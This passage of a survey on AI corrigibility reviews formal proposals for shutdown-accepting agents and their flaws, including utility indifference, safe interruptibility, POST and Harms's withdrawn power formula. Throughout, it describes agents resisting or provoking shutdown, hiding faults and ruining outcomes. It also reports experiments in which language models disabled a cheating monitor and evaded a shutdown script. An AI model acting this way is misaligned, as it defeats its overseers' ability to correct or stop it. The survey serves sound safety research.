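4. U gives it a reason to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues offered the list as a minimum and said they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. They used the button as a small model in which the difficulties would be easy to see, and did not expect anyone to add one to a real machine.

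"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) argues that two quick fixes fail. The first makes the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it treats human objections as information. If such an agent were told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require, it would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. The second fix penalises deception and manipulation. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would then look for ways to influence them that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

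### Utility indifference

The simplest combination gives the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and c if someone presses the button and shuts it down. If the robot leaves the programmers alone, they press with probability 0.5. It can lower the probability to 0.1 by hiding its faults, or raise it to 0.9 by misbehaving on purpose, but the effort of doing either reduces the 10 to 9. The robot's expected utility is then 5 + 0.5c if it leaves the programmers alone, 8.1 + 0.1c if it hides its faults, and 0.9 + 0.9c if it misbehaves.

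| Action | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hide faults | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Misbehave on purpose | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The robot hides its faults if shutdown is worth too little and provokes the programmers if shutdown is worth too much. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general. A balanced value such as c = 10 works here, but if the robot's prospects improve, for example because it wins a lottery, it again has a reason to avoid shutdown.

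Utility indifference, which they adapted from Armstrong, recalculates the balance for every action. If the agent first takes action a and somebody then presses the button, it receives U_S plus a correction term:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E is the expected value. The first part of f(a) gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected utility of action a is then E[U_N | no press, a], whether or not anyone presses the button.

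Several theorems follow. After a press, the agent acts as a maximiser of U_S, so it shuts down. Before a press, it chooses exactly as a maximiser of U_N would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. It will not accept even the smallest loss in U_N to change the probability of a press.

The agent also won't give up any utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Software that ignores the stop signal is worth 10 under U_N and −1,000 under U_S, because the machines will not halt. Software that obeys the signal is worth 9.99 under U_N and 0 under U_S. The correction term cancels the 1,000, so the agent compares 10 with 9.99 and writes the software that ignores the signal. This violates desideratum 4, and it follows from the same theorem that protects the programmers from manipulation that requires giving up utility.

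In the second failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm built, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth E[U_N | no press] = 10. The agent therefore builds it, which violates desideratum 3. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people will press the button.

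The theorem about manipulation remains true, but it covers only actions that lower utility under U_N and change the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues had warned that this description was neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and the arm shows why. They thought counterfactual reasoning (asking what would happen if the button had no effect, rather than what is likely given that nobody pressed it) might fix this failure.

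The failure with the machinery looked harder to repair because it exposed a conflict between two desiderata. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button cannot also sacrifice some U_N to preserve the button, so "otherwise" in desideratum 5 needs a more exact meaning. Even U_S is hard to write down, because it is unclear whether an agent halfway through a construction project should drop its cranes at once or spend days taking the building apart. According to the LessWrong page *utility indifference*, an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein also undermines a related version of the construction. The correction term in that version contains a negated utility function, which the page describes as a warning sign in any design.

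### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) asks how an agent that learns by trial and error should treat repeated interruptions. In the example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff switch the robot off and carry it indoors. The robot may learn that going outside yields less reward and stay in, although nobody wanted to change its task.

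"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, so that the agent appears to have decided to stop. When someone presses the button, the interruption takes effect with probability θ, which starts below 1 so that the agent can explore and rises to 1 over time. The agent's ordinary policy is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any replacement behaviour, some such schedule for θ lets the policy become optimal in the long run, judged as if there were no further interruptions. The strong and weak versions of this definition correspond to the two kinds of asymptotic optimality in Leike and Hutter's list.

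Interruptions affect two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differently. Both keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, they update it using the reward plus the discounted value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes, which an interruption may have forced.

In the paper's small example, the discount factor is 0.5. An agent can stay in a safe state and earn 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can also move to a second state and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but an interruption there may force it to take an action worth 0. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns these lower values and avoids the second state, while Q-learning still values moving at 2.

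Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it tries every action infinitely often. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one forced by the interruption. They also proved the weak version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They did not use AIXI because its optimality depends entirely on its prior.

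An agent whose behavior isn't biased by interruptions can still prevent them. For example, a robot that plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it again might dismantle its off switch because it needs the wire. Orseau and Armstrong proved that the policy that is optimal without interruptions always satisfies their definition, so this robot satisfies it. The definition excludes the warehouse robot that stays indoors, even though that robot doesn't resist anyone.

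The best defence of "Safely Interruptible Agents" is that it addresses a narrower problem. The paper assumes that the designers have already written a correct reward function, and it asks how to keep human interventions from distorting what the agent learns. For that purpose, the agent should ignore the interruptions when learning. The paper also gives a case where this would be wrong. An agent that will be switched off at two o'clock every night should prepare for it, and this might need a completely different solution.

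### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the desiderata to three. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The paper drops the earlier requirements that the agent repair the button, accept other modifications and build obedient successors.

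Thornley then proved three theorems about agents in general, including many agents that no utility function can describe. The first is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. Most of the conditions are mild. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and it prefers higher chances of outcomes it likes better.

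The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts could have a short life or a long one and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that any two options are either equally good or one is better, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the pairs. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to that short life. In at least 30 pairs, then, it prefers one life to the other and has a reason to manipulate the button.

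According to the third theorem, patience makes an agent more willing to make sacrifices to control whether it shuts down. Suppose the agent is indifferent between shutting down after discovering 5 facts today and staying on to discover 5 more tomorrow. If it would also give up 1 fact today to gain 2 tomorrow, it prefers 4 today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it will sacrifice a fact to stay on. If it would refuse 1 extra fact today if that meant losing 2 tomorrow, it also prefers 5 today followed by shutdown to 6 today and 3 tomorrow, so it will sacrifice a fact to be shut down.

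Thornley uses these theorems to guide the search for a design. An agent that is certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions, so a designer can check each condition to see whether a useful agent could do without it. The obvious one to drop is the condition that the agent does not dislike manipulating the button as such. Dropping it would mean training the agent to dislike button manipulation, which is a complex concept, and Thornley doubts that anyone could become confident that the trained dislike was general and strong enough.

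Completeness is the more promising condition to give up. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and may still have none if the salary for lawyers rises slightly. Under a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent likewise has no preference between trajectories (full sequences of states and actions) of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Suppose the fact-discovering agent can either allow shutdown or give up one fact to resist it.

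| Action | Short life | Long life | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 facts, probability 0.9 | 10 facts, probability 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Resist shutdown | 4 facts, probability 0.1 | 9 facts, probability 0.9 | 8.5 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts resists shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST, and also will not give anything up to shift probability between options it does not rank, compares 5 facts with 4 and 10 facts with 9. It allows shutdown because doing so is better in both comparisons.

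The argument holds only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent, so an agent could still build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. The best defence of POST is that it replaces the concept of resisting shutdown, which depends on human judgement, with the length of a trajectory, which a program can count. POST would also work in an agent whose other goals had turned out wrong.

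*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way on small grids. The agents learned to choose randomly between lives of different lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each length. Thorstad objects that the designers gave up performance for safety. In one grid, a life lasts two steps, or five if the agent reaches a button that extends it. The agent still picks each length half the time even if the longer life yields a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, which is better measured by the expected number of coins.

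*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences, and treats shutdown as part of a game between a person and an AI assistant. It has a similar list of three requirements and adds another, that preferences about shutdown and preferences about everything else should not depend on each other.

### Nayebi's ranked components

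Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returned to the five desiderata of 2015 and first argued that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off, which gives it a reward of 0 forever, or rewire itself so that every later reward is more than twice the highest ordinary one. Some states that people consider catastrophic also give the agent a positive reward. An agent that maximises its total reward will rewire itself, and it will resist shutdown whenever it earns more reward by staying on.

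His remedy is to score the agent on five components in order of priority:

1. deference, which means waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. truthfulness
4. low impact, measured by a version of the attainable utility penalties for side effects
5. the task itself

Nayebi adds the five scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority score cannot outweigh a higher-priority one. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough if task utility lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval moves the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 14 points, while truthfulness, low impact and the task together can add back at most 13. In a one-round game, he proved that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and sends only true messages.

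The negative result shows that rewards of a certain kind fail, under assumptions that guarantee rewiring beats every other action. It does not show that a single number must fail, since the weighted sum is itself a single number. The one-round game has no rewiring action. The first component also penalizes the agent for every action that a person has not approved, so it does more than make the agent accept shutdown. An assistant that sends no messages gets the maximum score for truthfulness.

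A second theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, with an allowance for learning errors. It applies only to agents that care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one. This limit follows from the assumption that the smallest of the theorem's three safety margins exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. That margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. The bound on the probability of failure also contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. When γ is below 1/9, this sum exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the bound is informative only if the learning errors are minute.

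Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his definition. An agent might idle until some other program halts and only then violate the definition, so a program that could always decide this would solve the halting problem. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Nayebi defends the scheme by contrasting it with training methods that blend all norms into one learned score, where nobody can tell in advance whether obedience or the task will take priority. His scheme ranks the norms explicitly. He regards the remaining work as ordinary machine learning and names a signal that developers could use for each component, such as a language model's probability of stopping as a measure of deference. These signals are five further definitions, and the guarantee depends on how well they fit the components.

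### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first posted in October 2025) defines corrigibility as a property of goals and covers changes of goal as well as shutdown. A goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that the agent would keep it, even when someone sends an update through an official channel, would not change the agent's best actions. This definition doesn't need a list of the ways an agent might resist.

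Hudson also gives a method for making almost any goal corrigible. It first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so that the agent never gains by blocking updates in other ways. It then replaces the goal with one that rewards each action by its predicted value under the old goal, assuming the agent refuses all updates, and adds a small bonus if the agent actually accepts them. The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action and cares about nothing that comes later.

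Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target. The direct path crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. A detour, which lowers the reward by 2, leads past a button that disables the tile.

| Action | Old goal | New goal, bonus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
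| Detour, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the new goal, the robot takes the direct path and accepts shutdown, as its designers intended. Hudson proved that the new goal is corrigible, that it performs as well as the old one until the first request, and that no other corrigible goal performs better.

The method also deals with the coin toss. Hudson calculates the reward as if the agent refused all updates, so an arm that presses the button after tails changes nothing. Watching is worth 5, and building the arm is worth 5 minus the cost of the arm. Soares and colleagues had suggested this kind of counterfactual reasoning.

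Their other complaint still applies. The transformed agent has no reason to keep the update channel working, and Hudson grants that it may block shutdown as an unintended side effect. The method also doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when it gives up nothing by doing so. Hudson extends the method to successor agents by adding a penalty for creating incorrigible ones, but the extension takes the set of actions that create such agents as given. The paper does not fully define what counts as creating an agent.

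In experiments on small grids, agents trained with the transformation usually accepted official shutdown signals on the way to the target, while agents trained by the other methods almost never behaved as intended. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating in their reasoning. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. This fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal, though the models still cheated in about 92% of cases. This experiment tests whether models follow a description of the goal, and Hudson expects training with the transformation to make the behaviour more robust.

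The transformation keeps performance on the old goal better than POST does. Hudson also objects that POST makes an agent with a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command act as if survival were certain.

### Shutdown as a goal, and shutdown only in some circumstances

Two other lines of work abandon the third desideratum of 2015. In one of them, according to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), Martin and colleagues showed in 2016 how to build an agent that seeks its own shutdown. The agent receives a negative reward in every state except an inescapable "death" state, where the reward is 0, so it goes there as soon as it can. Such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

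Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defended making shutdown an AI's only final goal. They argued that this avoids some of the dangerous subgoals that other aims produce and creates trip wires for dangerous abilities. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the trip wire idea. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Its first goal is to get itself shut down, and if it fails at that, it should help its users. The designers make the inner sandbox deliberately weak and put a shutdown button outside it, so that an AI too weak to escape does useful work but one that becomes dangerous switches itself off. If unrestricted access to the web would be worrying, for example, they set up a website that shuts the AI down at the first visit.

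The obvious objection, raised in 2015, is that the AI will do harm so that people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their approach can overcome this, and Conitzer's design is meant to give a dangerous AI an easier way to shut itself down. Conitzer lists many other worries. The AI might blow up the world to be sure of shutting down, or first create other AIs to guarantee the shutdown. If the goal is to press the button, the AI might find a way to press it and keep running. People might also respond to every shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the valve no longer works. The best argument for the proposal is that it does not rely on people recognising the danger in time and being willing to give up a profitable system. Developers can also combine it with other safety methods.

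Thorstad changes the definition for a different purpose, to assess arguments that AI threatens human survival. His version says an agent should shut down on request in certain circumstances, should not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. For his purpose, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He drops the ban on causing shutdown requests because it might be good for an agent about to cause a catastrophe to encourage its own shutdown.

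Given this narrower target, Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem does not show that the problem is hard. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to stay on until a person asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would end badly, and an agent that cares about human wishes may dislike ignoring it. This assumes that future agents will care enough about those wishes, and Thorstad wants those who warn of catastrophe to defend their own assumptions on this point. The 2015 example of the drugged humans is a partial answer, since that agent also learns from people and still resists correction.

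Thorstad also shows that whether a model resists shutdown depends heavily on what counts as resistance. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that their next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided shutdown and went on to later problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models that shutting down meant continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared.

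An agent can satisfy his first two conditions while resisting every shutdown request except those made in truly catastrophic circumstances. This is a weakness in practice because people usually want to stop a system when they suspect a problem, before they know whether it would lead to a catastrophe.

### Whether the definitions are converging

The table compares each proposal with the five desiderata of 2015.

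| Proposal | 1. Shut down on request | 2. Do not prevent requests | 3. Do not cause requests | 4. Obedient successors | 5. Otherwise pursue the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong | Rewritten: an interruption overrides the policy | Rewritten: interruptions do not bias learning | Rewritten in the same way | Dropped | Kept, in the long run |
| Thornley | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Rewritten: "competently" |
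| Nayebi | Rewritten: wait for approval before acting | Kept, and extended to gradual loss of control | Kept | Kept: successors copy the five components | Kept, with the lowest priority |
| Hudson | Kept, and extended to all changes of goal | Kept for prevention that costs something | Kept | Kept in an extension | Kept |
| Conitzer | Rewritten: shut down whenever possible | Kept, since the AI wants to shut down | Reversed | Named as a worry | Demoted to a secondary goal |
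| Thorstad | Limited to certain circumstances | Limited to certain circumstances | Dropped | Set aside | Rewritten: "competently" |

All six keep some form of the first, second and fifth desiderata, but they disagree about the third. Only two keep the fourth, and both assume that someone has already identified which actions create new agents. Honesty and the repair of safety measures, both part of the broad 2015 description, have mostly disappeared, although Nayebi includes truthfulness. Some of the disagreement reflects different purposes. Another line of work defines corrigibility by the power people keep over the system.

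Researchers agree more on how to build an agent that accepts shutdown than on what to call corrigible. Utility indifference, safe interruptibility, POST and the corrigibility transformation all make an agent plan as if shutdown would never come or as if its actions could not affect the chance of shutdown. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with the shutdown button, but also any reason to keep the button working.

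In 2015, Soares and colleagues asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. Under the four designs that ignore the button, the agent spends none. Nayebi ranks access to the switch above the task, and Hudson's penalty for creating incorrigible successors is larger than any possible gain, so under these designs the agent spends as much as necessary. Soares and colleagues had already objected to both approaches, because the first leads the agent to build machines that nobody can stop, while the second may lead it to waste valuable resources on repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

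## Corrigibility as human power: a formula its author withdrew

Most designs for getting an AI to accept shutdown start with an agent that has a task and then try to add obedience. In *0. CAST* (CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target"), Max Harms (2024) proposed leaving out the task. The AI's only goal would be to keep a particular person or group, called the principal, able to understand, direct and correct it. It would do other work only because the principal asks for it. Harms is a researcher at MIRI, but he presented CAST as independent work that his colleagues might not endorse.

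Harms thinks that obedience, openness, caution and willingness to shut down all come from one simple property. Researchers tried in 2015 to build corrigibility from separate desired properties, which he compares to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. He also argues that any goal besides corrigibility gives an AI a reason to resist correction.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) illustrates the intended concept with short stories. In one, an AI told to maximise a company's profits first asks over what period and by what methods, and makes sure the principal can stop it at any time. In another, a principal orders the AI to kill a burglar. The AI warns that nobody can undo a killing and suggests disabling the man instead, but obeys when the principal insists. Potham and Harms count this as corrigible, so the concept concerns who is in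 control, not whether the AI acts well.

### The formula

Harms wanted to measure how much control the principal has. Roughly, his formula takes how good the world turns out, by a person's values, when the person's actions follow those values, and subtracts how good it turns out when the actions follow other, randomly chosen values. He called the difference power. (The alignment researcher Alex Turner uses the word for a different quantity, an agent's average ability to achieve many possible goals.)

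The exact version draws two value functions, v and v′, independently and at random. A value function gives every outcome a number within a fixed range. Here v judges the outcome, while v′ is what the person wants. If f(wants, acts) is the outcome when a person wants one thing and acts like someone who wants another, then, leaving out chance in the person's actions and their effects,

power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))]

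where E is the average over the random draws. In the first average, the mismatch term, the person wants v′ but acts, as if by mistake, like someone who wants v. In the second, the match term, the person wants v′ and acts accordingly. In both terms, v judges the result.

The mismatch is meant to distinguish obeying people from reading their minds. In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, so her dinner has an expected value of 44.5. If her orders followed random tastes, all three dishes would be equally likely and dinner would be worth 13.3 on average. Alice's power over dinner is the difference, about 31, and it rises to about 57 if the servants never make mistakes. But if they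 read her body language and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, her power is 0 because her orders have no effect.

Harms drew v and v′ from a fixed distribution, Q, in which simpler value functions are more likely. If he had used the actual probabilities of the person's values, an AI could have raised its score by making those values more random.

The full formula for corrigibility subtracts the power a person would have if the AI did nothing from the power they have under the AI's policy, then multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1. This number falls as the AI's policy changes the person's likely values, which discourages brainwashing. The formula also discourages the AI from forcing people's choices. When a reader asked whether the AI might make everyone order whatever was easiest to supply, Harms showed that power would then be 0, because the orders would no longer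 depend on what people wanted.

Harms pointed out several faults himself. The protection against brainwashing would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy, since that might change someone's values. If the formula gave equal weight to every moment in a long period, the AI might refuse to shut down because the principal might want its help later. "0. CAST" says the measure "almost certainly" fails to capture what Harms means by corrigibility, but that it solves the shutdown-button problem better than any other solution he had seen.

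### How the formula rewards ruin

In November 2025 Harms announced that the formula had a far worse fault. An AI that maximised it would have a reason to escape human control, take over the Earth and make the universe as terrible as possible.

Suppose Alice wants either a garden or a library, with equal probability. Each of her two possible value functions assigns 1 to the world with what she wants, 0 to the world with the alternative, and −10 to a third world, which is in ruins. The AI knows what Alice wants, hears what she requests and can bring about any of the three worlds.

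An obedient AI always provides what Alice requests. A ruinous AI provides it only when the request differs from what she wants, and ruins the world when the two match. The table shows the mismatch term minus the match term for each combination of v and v′.

| v, which judges the outcome | v′, what Alice wants | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | Garden | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
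| Garden | Library | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Library | Garden | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Library | Library | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so ruining the world doesn't lower the AI's score. When v and v′ differ, the mismatch term rewards the AI for obeying a request that Alice doesn't mean, and because the match term has a minus sign, it rewards the AI for a bad outcome when she does mean it. In practice, people usually request what they want, so the AI ruins the world. The score also rises by half a point for every extra point of harm, which gives the AI a reason to look for the worst world it can create.

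The factor that protects Alice's values doesn't help in this one-step model, because the AI acts after she has made her request and doesn't need to change what she wants.

### Why the flaw went unnoticed

The AI doesn't need to know v to do harm through the match term if it can create a world that almost every value function rates as terrible. Harms had originally thought the term was safe because it depends only on v′, so the AI could not use it to do much harm to v in particular. He came close to seeing the problem in 2024, when he observed that an AI could increase power by ensuring that worlds that suit one set of values are bad by the standards of others. He wasn't sure how much this mattered and wrote that it probably needed more thought.

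The dinner example could not have exposed the problem. In it, Harms assumed that each dish's value is a random whole number from −100 to 100. Every dish is therefore worth 0 on average, so the match term is 0 whatever the servants bring, and they score highest by obeying. Adding a poison that everyone rates at −100 would have exposed the problem.

Harms found the flaw 17 months after publishing the formula, while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. None of the other researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed it. He added that few people had examined the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had checked it seriously. One reader who had questioned him about the formula had concluded that the one-step version looked fine.

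Potham and Harms included a formal measure of corrigibility in their June 2025 research plan, citing the 2024 formula. One of their five training methods was to use such a measure as the reward for agents interacting with simulated principals, then train language models on the successful runs. Harms had warned in 2024 that it would be a grave mistake to make his formulas central to training a very powerful AI.

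Nobody had proved much about the formula. Harms had argued informally that maximising it would make an AI obedient, but a simple calculation was enough to refute this. In the example with the garden and the library, an AI chooses one of three worlds for each of four combinations of wants and requests, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible AIs. A short program that scored all of them would find that the ruinous AI scores highest. An automated prover could also have derived this result if someone had asked it what maximises the formula and included a world that everyone hates.

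The result was easy to judge, because rejecting an AI that ruins the world doesn't require a theory of corrigibility. The missing step was a deduction of a kind machines now do well. This case therefore supports the bottleneck claim less strongly than the 2015 desiderata do. Researchers can see the consequences of those desiderata clearly and still disagree about how much an agent should sacrifice to keep its shutdown button working.

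### Attempts to repair the formula

Finding a replacement took more judgement. Harms first considered dropping the match term, which would leave power as E[v(f(v′, v))]. In the example, the obedient AI then scores 1 and the ruinous AI scores −4.5. But he had included that term so that a powerless person would have a power of 0. Without it, an AI that reads Alice's mind and ignores her requests scores 0.5, even though she has no control.

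Harms also objected that when a person's words are ambiguous, the AI can score well under the shortened formula by doing whatever typical value functions rate highly. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and influence, so the AI might gather power until the person clarifies the request. It would still have a reason to help people express themselves clearly, but the incentive to gather power worried Harms.

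His other repair keeps the subtraction but draws a third value function, v″, for what the person wants in the second term:

power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v″, v′))]

The person's actions in the second term now match their wants only by chance. Harms believed this change would stop the AI from gaining by knowing what the person really wants. It works in the example, where the obedient AI scores 0.5 and the ruinous AI 0.25, but he rejected it because it was more complicated, still had a minus sign and did not seem to capture what power means.

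The minus sign is still dangerous. Suppose the AI can also create a spoiled garden, worth 0 to someone who wants a garden and −10 to someone who wants a library, and a spoiled library, worth −10 to the first person and 0 to the second. An AI that answers every request with the spoiled version scores 0 − (−5) = 5, ten times as much as the obedient AI. Alice gets nothing she values, and the AI scores well only because the result would be worse for people with other values.

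One reader, in a review under *0. CAST*, suggested halving the subtracted term. This was supposed to stop the AI from ruining the universe, though not from gathering resources for its user. The change works in the original formula with two value functions, where the obedient AI scores 0.75 and the ruinous AI 0.5. It fails with three equally likely value functions, each with its own favourite world, because the obedient AI scores about 0.83 and the ruinous AI about 2.33. With more value functions, v and v′ coincide less often, so the AI loses less in the mismatch term by ruining the world whenever they do.

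Harms discarded the formula and kept it only as a cautionary tale. He advised readers not to trust his mathematics and to be extremely careful about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values. Critics of utility indifference had given a similar warning about negated utility functions.

### What Harms still defends

Harms still thinks corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. He argues that it is simpler than the whole of human values and that people are more likely to recover from a near miss, because an AI that is almost corrigible may still let people fix it, while one with slightly wrong values may resist. In a November 2025 debate on the podcast Doom Debates, he said that nobody should build a superintelligent AI at present, but that corrigibility is probably "the least stupid thing" to aim for if companies insist on building one.

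His opponent, Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at MIRI, agreed that corrigibility was a good target but doubted that developers could reach it by repeatedly finding and patching faults. Harms accepted much of this criticism in the essay where he withdrew the formula. He had compared corrigibility to a basin, in which an AI that starts near the bottom tends to roll down as people correct it. He now thinks this image hides the possibility that an AI that behaves almost corrigibly may need a completely different design to become fully corrigible. Developers may also run out of visible faults long before they have fixed the underlying ones. Harms thinks a good theory of how minds work would help developers know what to test.

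Some readers think the formula never mattered to the proposal. One reviewer of *0. CAST* had paid little attention to the mathematics and saw no clear need for it with current methods of building AI. The reviewer praised Harms most for warning against combining corrigibility with other goals. Harms had given some support to the view that the formula was unnecessary in 2024, when he wrote that if developers could only approximate it, they would do better to train an AI on carefully chosen examples. He trusted people to notice subtle failures in a concrete situation more than he trusted an equation.

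Training on examples still leaves the problem of definition. One critic pointed out that Harms's proposal depends on the AI not manipulating people's values, but that nobody knows how to define manipulation. The critic asked how developers could choose consistent examples of it. Harms suggested starting with a narrow set of familiar tasks, identifying as many forms of manipulation in them as possible, and training the AI to stay passive outside those tasks. Another commenter called the problem a loose end that might not be fatal to the proposal.

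Experiments could show whether training on examples works, but Wilbin, introducing an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025, reported that essentially no empirical work on CAST had followed the theory. Harms has since become the sole manager of a new Corrigibility Research Fund, which planned to give away between $50,000 and $150,000 in one round, according to *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, he warns that AI companies might adopt the benchmarks his grantees build and end up with systems that only seem corrigible.

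## Impact and power: penalties for side effects and theorems about options

An AI system that accepts correction can still make mistakes that nobody can undo. A robot that carries a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase if its reward function doesn't mention vases. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything the robot should leave alone. Theorists have therefore looked for an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an agent changes its surroundings. Designers would subtract a multiple of this score from the agent's reward so that the agent does its task without needless side effects.

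### Why counting changes fails

The simplest impact measure counts how many things an agent has changed. If it counts moved objects, a robot that sweeps thousands of specks of dust off a floor has more impact than one that deletes the only copy of a hospital's records by pressing a single key. Counting other features could reverse the order, but to choose those features well, the designer must already know which changes matter. Many things, such as the hands of a clock, also change without the agent doing anything.

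Some earlier safety methods penalized an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that this penalty is too crude because it stops discouraging damage after the first irreversible act. Once a robot has broken one vase, it can never return to its starting state, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking ninety-nine more vases doesn't increase it.

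The same problem appears in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan made of squares, where an agent has to push a box out of its way. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. On the longer route, the agent pushes the box somewhere it can be pushed back from, but pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the exact starting state is never restored. Both routes get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

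### Relative reachability

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind proposed measuring how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in y, 0 if the agent can never get there, and otherwise the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best route takes. If x is the current state and b is a baseline state for comparison, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, the relative reachability penalty is

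average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

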